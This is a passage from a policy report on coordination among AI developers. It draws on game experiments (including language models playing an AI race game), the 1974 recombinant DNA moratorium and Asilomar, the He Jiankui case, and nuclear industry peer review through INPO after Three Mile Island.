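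People and Claude Opus 5 differed more than their averages suggest. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while every game by Opus 5 fell into two. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the highest risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. An evolutionary model of the game predicts similar rates of Unsafe choices, 99 and 2 percent. People chose Unsafe much less often than the model predicts at low risk and much more often at high risk.

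The rival's last move best predicted Claude Sonnet 5's choices, as it did people's, whereas GPT-5-nano's choices followed the gap between the players more closely. People's measured taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played, but describing a model's executive as very bold instead of very cautious raised the model's rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

Only two small OpenAI models played in larger races. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. These figures are weak evidence about whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, because each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races and the payoffs changed with the number of players.

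A model can also make a plausible move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues questioned another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Results also depend on which model the researcher picks and how they describe the company's boss, so language models are poor substitutes for human players in tests of AI policy.

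### Talk compared with fines

Since the 1950s, researchers have studied how communication affects cooperation in social dilemmas, where each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if all do. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 of their results and found that talk raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person in a group that talked cooperated more than about 84 percent of the people in groups that didn't.

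Face-to-face discussion had an effect of 1.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 for written messages, so a private meeting of executives may do more than an exchange of open letters. Talk also helped larger groups more than smaller ones, which is encouraging for an industry with several leading developers.

*Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, a similar review of 187 results, estimated an effect of 0.70 for punishment and 0.51 for reward, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both figures look smaller than the one for talk, but they come from different experiments, so a fair comparison would require testing talk and fines in the same game.

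*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) made that comparison. The title recalls Thomas Hobbes's view that agreements are worthless without force behind them. Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage shared resources such as fisheries and forests.

Eight students played together for 20 to 30 rounds. In the main version, each received 25 tokens a round and divided them between a private account, which paid a fixed return, and a shared pool. The pool paid well at first, but every extra token lowered the return on all the others. The group earned most when it put 36 tokens into the pool, while theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) gives the results as shares of the largest possible gain from the pool. The last figure in the table, for groups that chose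 their own fines, is from Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009).

| What the players could do | Share of the largest gain | Share left after paying for fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 62% |
| Fine each other, without talk | 39% | Improvement wiped out |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 69% |
| Agree on a joint plan and their own fines | 93% | 90% |

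Any player could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. Without talk, players fined each other so much, sometimes apparently out of revenge, that fining cost as much as it gained. Fining became worthwhile when players could talk once beforehand, probably because they then had an agreement to enforce.

The best result is less certain than it looks, because only six groups had the chance to design their own system, and the four that chose to may have been more cooperative from the start. The two that declined reached 56 percent of the largest gain and broke their agreements 42 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent in the other four.

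Talk alone worked better when players had fewer tokens to cheat with. In a version with 10 tokens per player, groups that talked earned almost the largest possible gain and broke 5 percent of their promises, compared with 13 percent when each player had 25. Players saw only the group's total, so they could tell that somebody had cheated but not who. They still complained ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), and this was often enough to make the cheat keep to the agreement again. Ostrom found that players responded to breaches by scolding or fining and then continued to cooperate, rather than using the grim trigger of the theoretical models, in which one breach ends cooperation forever.

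Later evidence supports talk more than it supports fines between players. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports another shared-resource experiment, in which players cooperated more when they could make agreements, even without fines. Letting players fine each other did not raise cooperation, whether or not they could also make agreements.

An experiment in rural Colombia came closer to testing a public rule than experiments in which participants fined each other. Villagers who used local forests decided how much time to spend harvesting in a game similar to the students'. In five villages, they could talk after the first ten rounds. In five others, the experimenters imposed a limit at the level best for the group, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection and a penalty for exceeding the limit. According to Ostrom, villagers under the rule harvested more than those who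 could talk. Because inspections were so rare, the result is evidence against weak enforcement. It also suggests that a weak rule can undermine people's willingness to restrain themselves.

### A danger line that nobody can see

The threat of a catastrophe can sometimes enforce cooperation as a fine would. Suppose ten players can give up tokens worth $1 each, and every player will lose $20 unless the group gives up at least 100 tokens. If each player plans to give up 10, anyone who gives less will save at most $10 but lose $20. This is an assurance game, and talk can help the players agree on 10 each. Barrett argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that climate agreements would likewise need no other enforcement if countries knew the threshold for catastrophe.

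Now suppose the players know only that the required number lies somewhere between 50 and 150, with every number equally likely. Giving up a token costs a player $1. Within that range, it reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 20 cents to that player and $2 to the whole group. Each player therefore does best to hold back tokens, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. If the players knew that the number lay between 95 and 105, a token would reduce the risk by ten percentage points, worth $2 to the player alone, and giving it up would make sense again. In this example, cooperation becomes possible when the range is narrower than 20 tokens.

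In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this reasoning with groups in a laboratory. When players knew the threshold, they were almost certain to avoid the catastrophe. Uncertainty about how much harm the catastrophe would do made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the amount of uncertainty and found that behaviour changed sharply around the dividing line their theory predicted.

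Talking beforehand did not overcome the harm done by uncertainty about the threshold. In threshold experiments where players could first make proposals and pledges, those who knew the threshold gave close to what they had proposed and pledged, while those who didn't know it pledged less than they had proposed and gave less than they had pledged. Uncertainty did the most harm in a harder version of the experiment in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, where players did not know the odds of each possible threshold. Even then, groups did better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

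AI resembles this harder version. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before it could cause a catastrophe, and there is no agreed way to assign probabilities to the possible answers. A developer can always hope that its next model will still be safe. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy avoids this difficulty by assuming that both firms can see the safety threshold. AI may even be worse than the climate case in one respect, because a single developer might cross the threshold while all the others hold back, whereas emission cuts add up across countries.

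Doubt about whether anyone could build superintelligence made a pause more attractive in Roussel and colleagues' model, but not knowing where the danger starts makes a pause less attractive.

Better science could help by narrowing the range, though Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up implies that a modest improvement might have no effect if the range is still too wide. Developers could instead agree on an artificial line, such as a score on a test for dangerous capabilities. But crossing an artificial line does not in itself cause a disaster, so something else has to deter developers from crossing it.

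### Small stakes and large companies

The largest bonus anyone could earn in the human AI race experiment was £5, while frontier developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Ostrom's experiments do not show what happens when stakes rise, because she and her colleagues halved the payment rate in the 25-token version to keep earnings similar. Cheats could overuse the pool more in that version, and talk worked less well. A much larger prize for cheating seems unlikely to make promises more reliable. However, a setback in the AI race game cost a few pounds and hurt only the player who suffered it. Executives who believe that a disaster could kill them and their families have a stronger reason to be careful than any participant had.

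Using students as subjects is a smaller problem than it may seem. More than 200 Colombian forest users behaved broadly as students had in similar games. In Brazil, fishers who gave more to the group in an experiment also used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape, so their choices in the game matched their conduct at work. But these people were deciding for themselves, while a chief executive who makes a sincere promise also needs the support of the board and investors, and may lose the job before the time comes to keep the promise.

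The short length of the games could bias the results either way. Companies deal with each other for years, so they have more time to build trust or retaliate. But in the shared-pool game, a player who cheated gained a few cents, everybody saw the group's total, and all eight players began the next round with the same number of tokens, whereas an AI developer that hides its progress may gain a lasting lead. None of these experiments combined talk with a large prize for the winner, since the AI race game had no talk and the shared-pool game had no such prize. Balliet's average therefore probably overstates what talks between frontier developers can achieve.

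## Genetic engineering: the 1974 moratorium and the Asilomar conference

The best-known case of competitors slowing down through consultation comes from biology. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different species. They usually copied this recombinant DNA by growing it in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether this work might create a microbe that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics.

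The first laboratory to hold back did so alone. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in animals, into *E. coli*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that a virologist who heard of the plan urged Berg to stop it. Mertz dropped the experiment and Berg suspended the whole line of work. Their restraint gave an opening to Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who were working with other DNA and in 1973 became the first to clone genes. The restraint also didn't remove the danger. Time's *Doomsday* reports that other scientists were soon requesting plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria, for the same kind of experiment that Berg had given up.

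Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, therefore called on scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment, in a letter of 26 July 1974 titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to prepare guidelines, and proposed an international meeting.

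The signatories had no power to punish anyone who refused, but in Britain the Medical Research Council in effect banned the same experiments. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that the British public was already worried, because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", which may be true, although nobody was inspecting laboratories.

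### Matching precautions to risk

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Peterson counts 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. A few of the scientists worked for companies, including Merck and General Electric. Some participants feared that calling any experiment hazardous would make the moratorium permanent, while others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists seemed complacent. Berg later recalled that the debate shifted when somebody suggested grading experiments by risk and taking stricter precautions with the riskier ones.

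Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

| Level of risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Makes a new organism that is unlikely to be more harmful than the original | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces sprays |
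| Moderate | Could well make an organism that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The disease or damage could be severe | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

A biologist who wants to copy random fragments of monkey DNA in *E. coli* needs a moderate-risk laboratory, and must use bacteria and plasmids shown to grow poorly outside it. This is because the DNA of warm-blooded animals, especially primates, is more likely than other DNA to contain hidden viruses that can infect people. For fragments of frog DNA, a low-risk laboratory is enough if the biologist uses the safest bacteria available. A low-risk laboratory is also enough for monkey DNA once the biologist has purified a fragment, knows what it does and can judge it harmless.

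A few experiments remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. Most other work could resume, ending the general pause after seven months.

The meeting was voluntary, but the participants also had reason to fear the consequences of failing to agree, and they discussed the prospect of lawsuits and legislation. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* quotes Berg's warning that if their recommendations looked self-serving, "we will run the risk of having standards imposed." In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the few non-scientists at the meeting recalls that his task was to tell the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped.

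### From consensus to conditions on funding

On 23 June 1976, the NIH turned the Asilomar consensus into guidelines that it described as stricter than the conference's recommendations (NIH, 1976). The guidelines combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, for example, only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory on average. Cloning the human insulin gene from natural DNA required P4, the level used for the most dangerous known microbes.

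The guidelines bound the NIH's own laboratories and everyone it funded. Other federal agencies soon imposed them on the research they funded. No statute required compliance, but the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could withdraw its support, which would have been a heavy penalty for a university laboratory. The guidelines were therefore a binding intervention, as this report uses the term, imposed through grant conditions.

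Even with this penalty, not everyone complied. According to Yi, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing to clone the insulin gene in early 1977 when a young scientist there used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the resulting bacteria for a time before destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

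The guidelines applied to private firms only if they took federal money. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that most industries decided to comply voluntarily, but gives no inspection results. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in April 1976, managed to compete without a P4 laboratory by hiring chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, which the restrictions on natural DNA didn't cover. The artificial gene contained none of the unknown fragments that had caused the concern, so the rules had pushed the company towards a method that was safer in that respect. Genentech used it to produce insulin in bacteria in 1978.

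Congress considered extending control to everyone. Bills introduced in 1977 and 1978 ranged from a complete moratorium to licences for researchers and laboratories. Two of them, S. 1217 and H.R. 11192, passed their full committees but never reached a floor vote. Another bill, introduced in 1980, would only have required firms and privately funded institutions to notify the government of their work, and it also failed. Scientists helped to prevent legislation. Cohen, who had signed the 1974 letter, campaigned against it.

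Some local governments went further than Congress. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted to halt the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied them. The board reached much the same view of the science as the scientists and recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards. In February 1977 Cambridge passed an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines, with some additions, compulsory for all recombinant DNA research in the city, whoever paid for it.

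The NIH relaxed its rules when no evidence of danger appeared. In 1981 it exempted most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 percent of studies used. That year David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, and a colleague proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. Although the risk seemed small by then, the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the guidelines mandatory, and the penalty in place, for institutions with NIH funding.

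### Why biologists could afford to wait

The Center for Genetics and Society has repeated the usual claim that the moratorium was unprecedented, "but it worked". The moratorium did at least coordinate people who were willing to stop. Berg's private restraint had not stopped others from planning the experiment he gave up, but no breach is known to have followed the public letter. The biologists also agreed without knowing how great the danger was or where it began, and this kind of uncertainty destroyed cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiments.

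However, they gave up little by waiting. A biologist who broke the moratorium might have gained a few months on a rival, but could claim credit only by publishing the experiment, which would have revealed the breach. An AI developer can profit from a faster training run without disclosing its methods. Biologists also had a personal reason for caution. When Berg had his staff tested after an earlier safety meeting in 1973, all of them had antibodies showing exposure to SV40, although none was reported ill. The biologists' situation was therefore probably closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma.

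Commercial interests had little reason to oppose a pause. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, during the moratorium, but the patent covered work they had already done, so delaying new experiments did not threaten it. Two years later, when laboratories were racing to produce insulin, new results were worth much more and discipline weakened, even though the same scientific community was working under stricter rules. This comparison is rough, since it rests largely on one breach and one observer, but it suggests that the low stakes of 1974 contributed a good deal to the moratorium's success.

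Most of the biologists at Asilomar depended on the same funder and needed the good opinion of the same colleagues, which made it easier for them to agree. Frontier AI developers have different investors, some of whom want them to move faster, and the Chinese and American companies answer to rival governments. People often attribute the Asilomar agreement to the small size of the community, but there were far more biologists there than there are frontier developers, so on numbers alone AI companies should find it easier to agree.

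If the experiments were nearly harmless, their safety record is weak evidence that the precautions worked. The low level of danger also meant that scientists could expect lighter restrictions each year. A truce among AI developers would be harder to maintain if the evidence showed growing danger, because each company would then have to accept longer delays while its products became more valuable.

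### Human embryos and one scientist who went ahead

Forty years after Asilomar, biologists tried consultation again. CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise gene-editing tool, had made it possible to alter the DNA of human embryos in ways that future generations would inherit, which is called germline editing. At an international summit in Washington in December 2015, the organisers declared that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use of germline editing until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They did not ask for an end to laboratory research.

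In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none warned the public. Chinese investigators found that he had raised his own money and forged an ethics approval. Chinese guidelines already forbade pregnancies from edited embryos but carried little punishment.

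The Chinese government acted quickly once the births were public. In the Berggruen Institute's *The humility of bioscientists*, Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, recalls that it closed He Jiankui's laboratory, cancelled his funding and jailed him. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. These penalties may deter others, but they came after the twins were born.

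Consultation failed in 2018 even though most scientists supported the consensus, because a single scientist who disagreed could break it. One scientist could in principle have broken the 1974 moratorium too, but nearly everyone with the skill to do the experiments then belonged to a small circle of laboratories. In 2018 a determined scientist could work outside that circle. China's weak rules failed for a similar reason, since nobody checked the clinic before the pregnancy.

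The boundary between editing embryos for research and editing them for pregnancy is still under pressure. Dattaro reported in *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* (June 2026) that American scientists had edited embryos with a more precise technique, though not for use in pregnancies.

### The argument over Asilomar as a model for AI

AI researchers have borrowed from Asilomar. In 2017, some of them met at the same conference centre and adopted a principle that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, years before the company pledges that began in 2023. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* likens the moral struggles of Berg and his colleagues to those in AI today. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (2026) asked whether AI leaders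 could follow the biologists, and described a problem in which "no one wants to slow down unless everyone does." If that is accurate, the companies are in an assurance game and a conference like Asilomar could help.

Participants at the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, held at Asilomar in February 2025, were more doubtful than celebratory. They opened it with what a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society calls a "burial ceremony" for the 1975 conference. AI was one of five themes, but according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, this theme covered AI in biotechnology, including its governance and intellectual property. The debate about self-regulation is more relevant to AI companies than this theme is.

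*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation, not the particular rules it produced. Roy Curtiss, who attended in 1975, told Greenfieldboyce (2025) that the scientists there "were essentially evaluating their own work and its impact on society." In WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, another participant, Alexander Capron, recalls that danger was the reason for the meeting, but most people were excited about doing the research. AI executives who discuss safety have the same conflict of interest, with much more money at stake.

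At the opening session in 1975, Baltimore ruled out discussion of engineering human beings and of military uses. When many of the original leaders met again 25 years later, joined by historians and ethicists, the group concluded that the conference had succeeded only because it limited itself to safety. Critics object that this left the public out of the decision about whether to develop the technology at all. A similarly narrow agenda is also harder to keep for AI, because military use and the balance of power between states are among the main reasons for racing.

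Peterson reports that in the summer of 1974, a company that sold the enzymes for cutting DNA told a buyer, in a printed notice enclosed with a shipment, that it supplied them on the understanding that the buyer would not use them for the deferred experiments. The notice was only a request, but a supplier that every laboratory needed could have refused to sell. This detail of the moratorium is less famous but may be more useful to AI, because AI developers depend in a similar way on a few makers of advanced chips.

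## Nuclear power: peer review after Three Mile Island

Unlike the biologists of 1974, who paused for seven months as a precaution, American electricity companies began inspecting each other's nuclear plants only after the Three Mile Island accident. But they are still doing it nearly half a century later.

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake but recovered in time. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

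Industry leaders later told the NRC (the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American reactors) that by May 1979 many of them wanted "a mechanism to help each other focus on safety." They announced their plan for one on 28 June, according to Mattson's NRC memo *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives* (1979). The president's commission on the accident later told the industry to set and police its own standards, and called for strict government rules as well. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in December.

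### How the utilities inspect one another

INPO is a private body whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) studied it as a possible model for offshore drilling. According to the commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, as of 2010 INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant, watching staff work and testing operators on a simulator.

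INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it immediately. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO named only the plants that received a 1. It told nobody else the grades, although it met with the NRC four times a year and notified the NRC of serious problems at particular plants.

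Low grades also mean higher insurance premiums. The utilities insure their plants against damage through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges highly rated sites less. No utility has tried to leave INPO, and one that did would probably lose this insurance.

INPO paid its staff of about 400 as well as the industry did, so it didn't have the shortage of expertise that often weakens government inspectors. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has asked whether the industry's funding of INPO compromises its impartiality. Outsiders have little means of finding out because INPO's grades are secret.

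### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of whether peer pressure could change a company that resisted it. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a confidential letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric, which operated the plant. Austin, the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC at INPO's request (Austin 1988).

INPO's inspectors had reported declining performance in December 1984. They returned a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", wrote again when the managers reacted defensively, and went to Philadelphia to see him privately. The insurer was entitled to a copy of every INPO report on the plant, so the company could not hide the bad grade from it. In June 1986 the regulator, the NRC, fined the company $200,000 for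 a series of operator errors, and in November its chairman met the chief executive to express concern. INPO raised the grade to 4 that autumn.

Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work on the shifts and make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to managers about what they saw, without result, and then went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the NRC no longer had "reasonable assurance" of safe operation. In the company's own investigation, witnesses described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

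*Changing Business as Usual* attributes the shutdown to INPO's concerns, but documents from the time suggest a different cause. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, wrote that the NRC ordered the shutdown after receiving information that March about the operators' behaviour. According to Pate's letter, the General Electric engineers reported that behaviour. By 2010, a grade of 5 was supposed to trigger a shutdown, but Peach Bottom had kept operating for more than a year after its first 5.

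After the shutdown, the chief executive asked INPO to form a panel of five industry advisers. The company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. INPO warned a board committee that the company's approach to running its reactors had not changed. At a public meeting in September, the company presented the trouble as confined to the plant, and the NRC's chairman rebuked its executives. A spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) called it "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give". INPO rated the plant 5 again that month. When its team presented the findings of a further visit in October, the chief executive asked why they were telling him about problems when the company had just reorganised.

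In his letter to the board, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and complained that nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held to account. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019) reports that Austin resigned about three weeks later. According to an NRC memo filed with Stello's paper, the company had made extensive management changes by March 1989, up to and including the chief executive.

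The NRC allowed a restart in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported that the NRC had earlier proposed fines for 33 operators and a record $1.25 million fine for the company. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the total cost at about $250 million, or roughly $10 million for each month the plant was idle.

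In Ostrom's experiments, a rebuke often got people who had broken an agreement to comply again. Philadelphia Electric was rebuked for more than two years, but its executives kept their jobs until the NRC had closed the plant and the shutdown was costing the company money every month. INPO still contributed a detailed judgement by experienced operators that senior management was at fault, which the regulator might have found hard to supply. The case also supports the idea of embedded evaluators. Six engineers who worked beside the operators on every shift found out within months what visiting inspectors had not, though a regulator outside the company had to act on their reports.

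### Fewer shutdowns, several explanations

American plants have improved a great deal since 1979. Emergency reactor shutdowns, or scrams, are a useful measure of this because they usually mean something has gone wrong and they put stress on the equipment. The figures below come from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). The Institute is the industry's trade association, but it drew on public data from INPO and the NRC.

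| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scrams in a year, median reactor | 7.3 (1980) | 0 (2000) |
| Share of full output that a reactor was able to supply, median | 62.7% (1980) | 93.4% (2018) |
| Unplanned shutdowns, all reactors | 285 (1988) | 48 (2019) |

The last row shows a fall from about 2.6 shutdowns per reactor to 0.5. Workers' average radiation dose fell by a factor of eight over 40 years. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its best category for 2025.

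It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO. Much of the improvement came late. In 1985, when INPO was already six years old, plants still had about 530 unplanned shutdowns, nearly six per reactor, according to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. *U.S. nuclear capacity factors* (Gallier, 2022) reports that the average plant produced only 57.5 percent of its capacity between 1984 and 1986. INPO may have needed time to build its authority, but the NRC was also changing the industry in those years. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as the start of a sudden and permanent tightening of safety regulation. State authorities also became more reluctant to let utilities recover their operating costs from customers.

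The regulator and the industry differ on who deserves credit for improved plant safety. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) lists the agency's own measures, such as keeping at least two inspectors permanently at each site. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive gives most of the credit to the utilities' own staff. Operators also learned from experience, as they would have done to some extent without inspections. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there are no American non-members to compare with members. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that concluded INPO's work had reduced unexpected shutdowns, but that study relied on a model of the industry.

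These measures also miss some dangers. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid leaking from the cooling system had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the high-pressure water. The corrosion had been growing for years while INPO regularly inspected the plant, and the plant's NRC performance indicators were all in the best category.

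The NRC, though a powerful regulator, did no better than INPO's peer review. The plant was producing power without obvious trouble, but in autumn 2001 NRC staff wanted it shut for an inspection by the end of the year because similar reactors had developed cracks. The owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that it had agreed largely to spare the company expense. FirstEnergy eventually paid a record fine of $5.45 million, and a further $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the NRC.

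### Why rivals' accidents matter

The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation of INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Before Three Mile Island, he found, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Utilities learned from the accident that the public and the government would blame the whole industry for the worst operator's mistakes. A well-run utility therefore had a selfish reason to care how other utilities ran their plants. Rees's explanation also relies on the NRC, which backs INPO and can close a plant that ignores its peers.

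Both parts are necessary. Their shared fate explains why utilities wanted to inspect each other. But a careless utility could still free-ride on the others' caution, and Peach Bottom suggests that peer pressure alone would not have stopped it. The blogger Jack Devanney adds a financial reason for mutual concern. Federal law requires all reactor owners to contribute when the damage from an accident exceeds the private insurance, so in effect they insure each other.

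It also helped that American utilities mostly did not compete for customers. Each had a regional monopoly, and state regulators set its prices to cover its costs, so a utility lost nothing by showing another how to prevent a fire.

Around 2000, many states opened their electricity markets, and about half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in safety at the plants that were sold and at those that stayed with regulated utilities. Emergency shutdowns (scrams), fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell at the sold plants relative to the others, although the estimates were imprecise. Hausman's explanation is that a reactor is cheap to run once built, so an owner selling at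 market prices loses a lot of profit each day it is shut down.

The improvement may be smaller than this, or absent. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods, and found a much weaker effect on scrams. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. Either way, the studies found no evidence that competition made the plants less safe.

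This is some evidence that competition doesn't always start a race to the bottom, but it applies only narrowly to AI, because power companies sell the same product as their rivals and there is no prize for being first. Hausman also warns that the result depends on a regulator able to close unsafe plants, and that it might not hold for a plant about to close permanently. The data cannot directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

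INPO now faces a harder test because new companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build small reactors of unfamiliar design. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme was taking part in INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Several others were considering it, but one thought it "too early" to commit. The NRC also plans to reduce its inspections, partly because it considers the industry's own safety culture so strong. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." Peach Bottom suggests that INPO could become less effective if the NRC uses its reviews to justify weaker regulation.

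### A similar body for offshore oil

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The commission that investigated it saw the shared fate that Rees had described, because one company's accident had damaged the whole industry. Oil companies could easily afford an inspection body, and government inspectors would never match their expertise. The government also controlled access to the seabed, so it could require companies to join the body before drilling.

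The oil industry already had a body that wrote safety standards, the American Petroleum Institute, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that the Institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". The Institute had resisted a proposed rule requiring every company to set up a full safety management system, and preferred voluntary guidance. European regulators had required such systems for years. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both.

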